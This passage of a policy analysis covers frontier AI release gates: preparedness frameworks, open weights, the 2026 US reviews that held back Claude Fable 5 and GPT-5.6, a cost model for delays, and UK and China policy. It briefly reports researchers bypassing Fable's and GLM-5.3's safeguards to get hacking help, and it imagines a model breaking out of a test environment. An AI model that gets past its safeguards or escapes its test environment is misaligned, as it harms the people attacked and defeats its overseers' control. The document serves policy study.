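Under OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, the company was to repeat its tests at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to *OpenAI preparedness framework*. Effective compute usually counts better training methods as extra computing power. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that by April 2025 the company could improve its models more often and sometimes without a major new training run. A rule based on compute could miss those improvements.

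Sorting updates by what they change would be better. A repair that only tightens a safeguard should go live at once and be tested soon afterwards, because a delay would leave the flaw open. For a small update that adds no tools or users, the developer could repeat a sample of the tests. If the developer gives the model new tools, lets it work alone for much longer or opens it to a new class of customers, the model should go back one stage, even if nobody has retrained it. A newly trained model would start at the laboratory stage.

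Small updates could get around this rule, as they could Amodei's waiting period, so testers should compare each update with the last version that had a full review. Suppose Tern succeeds in 1 percent of its break-in attempts, and the rules require a full review only when that rate rises by more than two percentage points from one version to the next. Five updates of two points each would take it to 11 percent, above its threshold of 10, without a full review.

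Updates also interrupt the count of clean days, so a developer that changes its model every two weeks would never reach 60. It could freeze one version for its partners while it improves another, or argue in the safety case that a change could not have affected the harm in question, so earlier sessions still count. Barrett and colleagues try a more ambitious approach in an example about a fictional robot maker that wants an AI agent to write its code. To support the claim that the risk stays below 1 in 10,000 for three months, including any updates, the company would need to know in advance how much the model might change. The researchers note that AI developers do not currently give customers safety cases they could build on.

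### Why open weights need the strictest gate

Publishing a model's weights makes most of the milestones useless. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that users can often remove the safeguards easily. The developer also can no longer guard, monitor or withdraw the model.

That leaves only the evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability, and testers have to gather it under harsher conditions than for a hosted model. They should remove the safeguards, train the model further on the dangerous task and give it the best tools available. They should also leave a wide margin, because people will use the same weights for years with better tools and cheaper computing power, and a model just below the threshold at release may be above it a year later.

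The year of general access gives testers time to discover abilities they missed and defenders time to repair what the model can attack. A year is longer than the usual gap between closed and open models. Hedlin cites AISI's July 2026 estimate that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking. Holding back a model protects very little if an equally capable one is already free to download. Judges should be able to take that into account, provided they test the other model and do not rely on the developer's word.

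Governments would also struggle to limit the damage after a wrong decision, since they often do not know who is running a model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, that much of this use was hard to track, and that ordinary tests might miss differences in how the models behave. A warning about a dangerous flaw might never reach many of the companies using the model.

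## How the US government's release reviews worked in 2026

Between April and August 2026, the Trump administration improvised the closest thing the United States has had to a government gate on frontier models. The arrangement held back models from two companies, but the public never learned what evidence would have been enough to release them.

The reviews began informally. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, the White House opposed the company's plan to share the model with about 70 more organisations. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that officials had no specific authority to block this and no concrete threshold for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have ignored them, at the risk of worsening an already poor relationship. Dean Ball called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

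In early May the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Officials were also considering a plan for the Pentagon to test AI models that federal, state and local governments use, as Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported. By 24 May the White House had a seven-page draft of an executive order, and Trump signed the final version on 2 June.

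### What the order says

Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a voluntary process:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how much hacking ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". The tests are classified, and agencies share results with developers "as appropriate".
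2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" that get the model early.

The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public may have to wait longer. The order sets no pass mark and specifies no consequences for poor test results. It also says that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Agencies had 60 days to work out the details with developers. Ten days after the signing, the government forced two models off the market.

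### Nineteen days without Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of Project Glasswing partners. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the ban covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

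The legal basis was export control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether that law applied. The government could have argued that each answer a foreign user receives is an export, but its letter named the two models and did not mention particular outputs.

The letter did not explain the security concern either. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on older and weaker models. Several found the same flaws, and every model tested, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

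If that account is right, the withdrawal protected almost nobody, because an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. But Anthropic wanted its product back online, and its first statement had mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities", not the code. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether it knew of something worse. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that Dario Amodei had resisted.

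Testing before release did not prevent the dispute. Anthropic says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers helped it attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. None found a universal trick that unlocks a wide range of hacking help. The trick Amazon found was narrow, and a rule requiring safeguards to block every narrow trick would be almost impossible to meet, because somebody will find one if enough people try.

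The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, and says it blocked the Amazon method more than 99 percent of the time. The new classifier also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help with the tests, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for research.

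Nobody outside the talks can say whether the classifier or the promises satisfied the government. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, which could refer to either. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, the government's testing body, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the safety case for the ban looks weak.

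### GPT-5.6 waits for approval

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. Instead, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners, which Sam Altman announced as "bad news". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes an Axios report that the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch on 8 July. OpenAI launched the model on 9 July, 13 days later than planned.

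It is unclear how much say the government had over the partners. PYMNTS reported that the administration had approved them, while OpenAI said only that it had told the government who they were. OpenAI said it did not think this kind of process "should become the long-term default", according to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026).

### A framework few people have read

The White House said it had met the order's 1 August deadline for the voluntary framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classified the tests and the threshold but not the framework, so most observers expected the government to publish the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that an official told reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day officials went through the framework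 with selected companies, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participants would get the details.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government relied on, according to its page *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Semafor reported that more than two dozen groups from the left and the right also asked for the text to be published.

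The government replied on 30 October that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list, which includes a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July. The government claimed exemptions for that document, including one for classified information, although the official's remark in August had implied that the document was unclassified. The government refused despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework was still secret in November.

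The government has good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret, since developers could train models on them and attackers could learn from them. It could still publish the pass mark, the appeal procedure and the names of the officials who decide, just as a driving examiner can publish what a driver has to be able to do without revealing the route.

The secrecy also hurts companies that don't build frontier models. In a declaration that Protect Democracy (2026) filed in court, the owner of a business called Legion says it builds on models that the government could suspend without notice, "under criteria I cannot read". Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that secrecy favours the large developers that have seen the rules, and notes that the White House largely left open-source developers out of its preview. However, Nvidia, whose chief executive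 supports open-source AI, sent staff to the August meetings.

### How much of a gate it was

The table compares the order and the two interventions of June with the four parts of a complete gate.

| Part | Executive Order 14409 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A classified level of hacking ability | None announced; Amazon's report prompted the controls | None announced |
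| Milestone | None stated | None announced; Anthropic added a classifier and made promises | None announced |
| Judge | The NSA director, but only on whether a model is covered | The Commerce Department | Unnamed officials |
| Consequence | None stated | Export controls three days after release | A request to limit the release |

The public could see that the government had stopped something and, in Anthropic's case, which department had done it, but could not see a threshold or milestone in any of the three columns. The framework might fill some of these gaps, but it did not exist in June, so officials can't have been applying it to Fable or GPT-5.6.

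### A licence or a request

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the liberal Center for American Progress, calls the arrangement a licensing system in practice. He made this case in the think tank's article and again that October in Lawfare, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026). He argues that after the export controls on Anthropic, OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as an order, though he concedes that no single step created a licence. He also worries that under secret rules, a president could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold back a company whose rival the president's family had invested in. These examples are hypothetical, and Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

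Writers on the right saw it much the same way. On the day of GPT-5.6's limited release, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said events had confirmed its author's earlier prediction that the order would create an involuntary approval system. Londoño, writing for the Cato Institute, considers the arrangement worse than even an FDA for AI, partly because the industry had no warning that the government might use export controls this way.

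The administration says that the reviews are voluntary and that the export controls were a separate response to a national security threat. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the order, presents it largely as a measure to defend computer networks. The text of the order supports the administration's account, and the government lifted the controls within three weeks. But the account does not explain the release of GPT-5.6 well. No export controls applied to that model, yet OpenAI changed its launch plans at the government's request and waited for officials to agree before going further.

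Just Security had predicted that courts would quickly block any mandatory permit system without a basis in statute. Anthropic complied the same evening and negotiated, so the courts had little chance to act. A company losing sales every day may prefer a quick deal to a lawsuit it would eventually win, especially if it is preparing to go public, as Anthropic was. Judicial review would protect developers more if courts had to hear such cases within days.

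### Which government tests first

The order gives US agencies access before any "other trusted partners", so the UK AI Security Institute would have to wait even if it counted as a partner. In August, Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify. In October, Conner still listed as an open question whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Kelly later reported that the UK institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic, but it is unclear whether the framework was the reason.

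The order of testing affects what an outside check can achieve. Suppose US agencies have Tern, the hypothetical hacking model, for 30 days, and the British institute gets it on day 31, at the same time as the forty security firms. The institute's findings would come too late to influence the release to those firms, though they could still influence general release. Testing at the same time would avoid this, and the institute might catch a flaw that the US agencies missed.

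The British institute also publishes much of its research, while the American tests are classified. CAISI has also shared information about models' abilities with the public, but Gizmodo reported in June that the White House had curbed its role. If only US agencies tested models before release, the public would depend on what those agencies and the developers chose to disclose. The argument for letting US agencies go first is that fewer people can misuse or leak a model while its flaws are unrepaired. That worry is reasonable, since the British institute's tests of Mythos 5 affected real people and organisations, but stricter test conditions would address it without excluding a second tester.

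### Gates without published milestones

The withdrawal of Fable shows that a government can stop a hosted model within hours, but also that this power is clumsy without preparation. The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic had offered the model to hundreds of millions of people and could not tell which of them were foreigners, so it withdrew the model from everyone. The California DMV can shrink a fleet of self-driving cars or require safety drivers again. An AI regulator would need similarly limited restrictions that developers had already shown they could carry out.

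A published milestone would have let Anthropic look for the problem before the launch. The company is now drafting one possible basis for such a milestone with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score each way round a model's safeguards on four questions:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
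- how easily others could find it

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon method would score low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same. A regulator could set a limit on the score, above which a developer must fix the flaw or withdraw the model. But the companies writing the standard are the ones it would bind, so somebody else should set the limit.

Supporters and critics of legal gates can both cite the events of 2026. Transformer blames this kind of improvisation on the lack of proper regulation, and the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* calls for rules that would also bind the next administration. Critics can reply that export control is already written law, and that officials stretched it to cover something new. Both readings fit because there were only two interventions, neither used a public standard, and nobody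 knows whether they prevented any attacks. To learn whether gates with published milestones work better, a government would have to announce such a gate in advance, apply it to several developers, and give reasons when a model fails.

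## What delay costs and what rivals do to a gate

In the summer of 2026, GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days late, and Claude Fable 5 became unavailable for 19 days. It is hard to judge whether such delays are worth it, because nobody can observe the harm they prevented or the good people would have done with the models in the meantime. Critics and supporters of gates disagree mostly about how large that harm and that good are.

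### A rule for how long to wait

A gate pays for itself if the expected harm it prevents is larger than the benefit people lose while they wait. Suppose a model could cause a harm worth *H*, the gate lowers the chance of that harm from *p* to *q*, and each week of delay costs users *b*. Then

longest justified wait in weeks = (*p* − *q*) × *H* / *b*

The numbers in this example are invented. Tern, the hypothetical hacking model, has a 1 percent chance of leading to a $500 billion harm in the year after its release. Tests and repairs at the gate would cut that chance to 0.5 percent, which would save $2.5 billion on average. If each week of delay costs users $200 million, the gate is worth a delay of up to 12.5 weeks.

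This is the break-even point, and the best wait is usually shorter. Suppose the first four weeks of testing save $2 billion and the next eight save only $0.5 billion. Waiting all 12 weeks still passes the rule, since it saves $2.5 billion and costs $2.4 billion. But stopping after four weeks would leave people $1.2 billion better off instead of $0.1 billion.

Suppose a rival releases an equally capable model without a gate, 12 weeks after Tern would have come out. Criminals can then use the rival's model, so the gate on Tern no longer prevents any harm. If the risk is the same in every week of the year, only 12/52 of the saving, about $580 million, remains, and the longest justified wait falls to about 3 weeks.

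| Change to the example | Longest wait, no rival | Longest wait, ungated rival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 weeks | 2.9 weeks |
| The gate cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, not 0.5 | 2.5 weeks | 0.6 weeks |
| A week of delay costs $50 million, not $200 million | 50 weeks | 11.5 weeks |
| The harm would be $1 trillion, not $500 billion | 25 weeks | 5.8 weeks |
| Half the risk falls in the first 12 weeks | 12.5 weeks | 6.3 weeks |
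| The rival takes 26 weeks, not 12 | 12.5 weeks | 6.3 weeks |

If the risk estimate is ten times too high, the justified wait will be ten times too long. People can guess a rival's arrival to within a factor of two or three, but they could easily be wrong about the chance of a catastrophe by a factor of 100. The rule is therefore more useful for calculating how much a given delay must reduce the risk to be worthwhile. At $200 million a week, GPT-5.6's 13-day delay would have cost about $370 million. Leaving rivals aside, the delay was worth it if it lowered the chance of a $500 billion harm by at least 0.07 percentage points, and people can debate whether such a reduction is plausible.

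When a rival appears, the justified wait falls sharply only if the danger is misuse, because criminals will pick whichever model is easiest to abuse. If the danger is that Tern itself breaks out of a test environment, a careless rival adds a second danger, but repairing Tern still prevents any harm Tern would have done.

### How soon an equal arrives

Open-weight models are the rivals that matter most for misuse. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures their lag as the time since a publicly sold closed model first scored as high on a common index. On 3 December, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

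The 64-day gap when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November is more relevant to a gate. It grew to 93 days only because another month passed. So a criminal who wanted Fable 5.1's level of ability without its safeguards had to wait about nine weeks. In the example, that wait would justify holding Tern back for only about two weeks. Other open models took longer to catch up: 95 days for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. Raschka adds that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

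The measured lag also depends on the test. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability since January 2026, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer one in hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag in hacking than in general ability. The Chinese model, released in June 2026, matched an American model from December 2025 in general ability and one from February 2026 in hacking. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones, perhaps because developers can train on public questions. A regulator that takes rivals into account should measure the lag in the specific dangerous capability its gate covers, using questions that developers have not seen.

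Open models' lag in hacking has shrunk. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at six to ten months through most of 2025, compared with four to seven months in the July 2026 estimate. Open models are also cheaper to run. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although neither open model got as far as Opus 4.6.

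Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the length of tasks that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. Mozilla measured a 4.4-month lag between the two, which open models would close in about 11 months if both rates held. The rates may not hold, since open developers learn partly from closed models and have less to copy as they get closer.

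### What users go without

While users wait for a new model, they still have the previous one, so they lose only the difference between the two. Fist, Khan and colleagues say in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI's abilities double about every seven months in software development and every five in cybersecurity. If that refers to the length of task a model can handle, a programmer who waits 12 weeks has a model that can handle tasks about three-quarters as long as the new one could. The programmer does lose something, but much less than a patient who has no other treatment while a drug is in trials.

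The loss recurs if every model goes through the gate. If a developer finishes a better model every 12 weeks but has to hold each one for 12 weeks, its customers are always one model behind. At $200 million a week, that costs more than $10 billion a year, so each hold has to prevent at least $2.4 billion of harm to justify the delay.

Limiting access to a model hurts some users more than others. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, objected to the restrictions on Mythos because open-source developers and small security teams also need advanced tools. Those developers and teams may have had alternatives. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), researchers could already find many of the same flaws without such models, and the security firm Aisle claimed that its own system beat Mythos in several tests.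 If so, the people without access lost less than Z.ai suggests, but the restriction also prevented less harm, because attackers can use other tools too.

A weekly figure also leaves out the effect on trust. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that AI will not spread through the British economy unless people trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust. A gate that prevented one widely reported disaster could therefore speed up adoption later, though nobody can say by how much.

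The design of the rule also affects how long developers are delayed. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, explains that Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power because thresholds reward a developer for making its models safer. A developer that meets a milestone in three weeks can release its model then, whereas a fixed waiting period, like the one Amodei proposes for internal use, lasts the same time however careful the developer is.

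### The defenders' head start

A rival's arrival matters less if defenders have used the wait to repair their software, because no model can exploit a repaired flaw. In the example, the ungated rival leaves about $3.8 billion in expected harm over the remaining 40 weeks of the year. Repairs made during the wait that cut this harm by a fifth would save another $770 million and raise the longest justified wait from about 3 weeks to almost 7. If the security firms that already have Tern also get a quarter of its total benefit, each week of delay costs only $150 million, and the wait can last 9 weeks.

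Project Glasswing is the closest real case. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before criminals had anything similar. According to the paper, this head start ended after about five months, when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. That model can also build complete attacks on its own, and simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Barry also ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model at hacking.

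Five months is a useful amount of time, but finding a flaw protects nobody until someone checks the report, writes a repair and gets users to install it. If users in the example get repairs for only a tenth of the flaws, the repairs cut the later harm by about 2 percent instead of 20, and the justified wait drops back to little more than 3 weeks. A regulator that delays a model to help defenders should count installed repairs and, if necessary, pay for more people to make them.

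There are signs that the people who repair flaws were already overstretched. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical flaws in October 2026, which some called "Black October", and cites a report that emergency response teams were under strain. Lambert takes this as a sign that the system was working, since more people and money were going into repairs, but expects the number of flaws to keep rising for a long time.

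Security fixes can even help attackers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model identified the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. A victim would only have had to load a web page. The more flaws defenders fix during a head start, the more information they publish that attackers can use, so software makers need to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

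Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that it is too late to restrict models like Mythos. That is true of abilities that downloadable models already have, but a gate on the next, more capable model would still give defenders the months before an open-weight model catches up.

### Rules in one country

On 6 December 2026 the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that testing before release should not become a legal duty. He feared that Britain might pass such a law and find it had "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Officials also worried that the UK AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. Reynolds added that making the risks disappear is "not as easy" as passing a law (Corbett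 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had argued the day before that independent testing should become an established requirement, as it is in aviation and medicine. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that she included open-weight models in this proposal. She also contrasted the more than £2 trillion spent on AI worldwide each year with the British institute's £80 million.

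The delay rule supports Reynolds where the danger is misuse from abroad. A British gate would make British hospitals wait for a model but would not stop a criminal in another country from using it to attack them, so Britain would get little protection from the delay. His case is weaker for harms that come from using the model in Britain, such as an agent that corrupts a hospital's records, because there the gate protects the people who wait.

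Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the parliamentary committee, replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Suppose a developer earns $3 billion a year there and releases four models a year. If each test cost $30 million and, at worst, two weeks of British sales, the developer would lose up to about $580 million a year, far less than the $3 billion it would lose by leaving. It would probably accept later releases in Britain and stay in the market.

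A company can much more easily withdraw the early access it voluntarily gives the institute, because it loses no sales by doing so. But if Kelly's report is right, leaving that access voluntary has not secured it either.

The British government would rather use its 2027 G20 presidency to agree on common rules. According to Business Quarter, its proposed Manchester Compact would cover technical standards, transparency and independent verification, and Britain could still introduce its own protections before the talks finish. Developers could hardly abandon all the G20's markets, and criminals would have fewer ungated models to use. But the G20 includes both the United States and China, and neither is likely to accept a gate it thinks the other will ignore.

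### Competition with China

Fist and colleagues warn that without an international agreement, rules for American companies could put them at a disadvantage against Chinese companies. If every American model had to wait 12 weeks and Chinese models did not, the three-month American lead in Raschka's figures would almost vanish.

A gate at release could lose American developers their lead in models on sale, but they could keep their lead in the laboratory because training and research would continue. The gate might even slow their rivals, who can't distil a model they have no access to. Gates on training or internal use put more of the lead at risk, since they delay the research itself.

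Chinese developers also sometimes delay releases for safety. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety work and gave selected security partners access first. Judging by Anthropic's tests, the safeguards were still poor.

Longer waits are less risky for the United States if it keeps its rivals further behind, which is one argument for controls on chip exports. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. These figures show where the chips are but not who rents time on them. The lag in hacking also narrowed while export controls were in force, so the controls may slow Chinese developers, but not enough to make a long wait safe.

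An agreement would help more, but each side would need a way to check that the other was complying. Fist and colleagues describe several possible methods, including chips that report what code they run, spot checks on calculations, and power meters that reveal what kind of work a data centre is doing. None of these is mature, and by their account barely 50 people worldwide work on them. Fist and colleagues want government and industry to develop the methods together now, although they are unsure whether slowing AI down would do more good than harm.

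A joint gate on release would be easier to check than one on training, because a developer can't publish a model's weights or open a service to the public in secret. Before release, each country would still have to trust the other's tests, but afterwards it could run its own, as CAISI did within about three weeks of GLM-5.2's publication.
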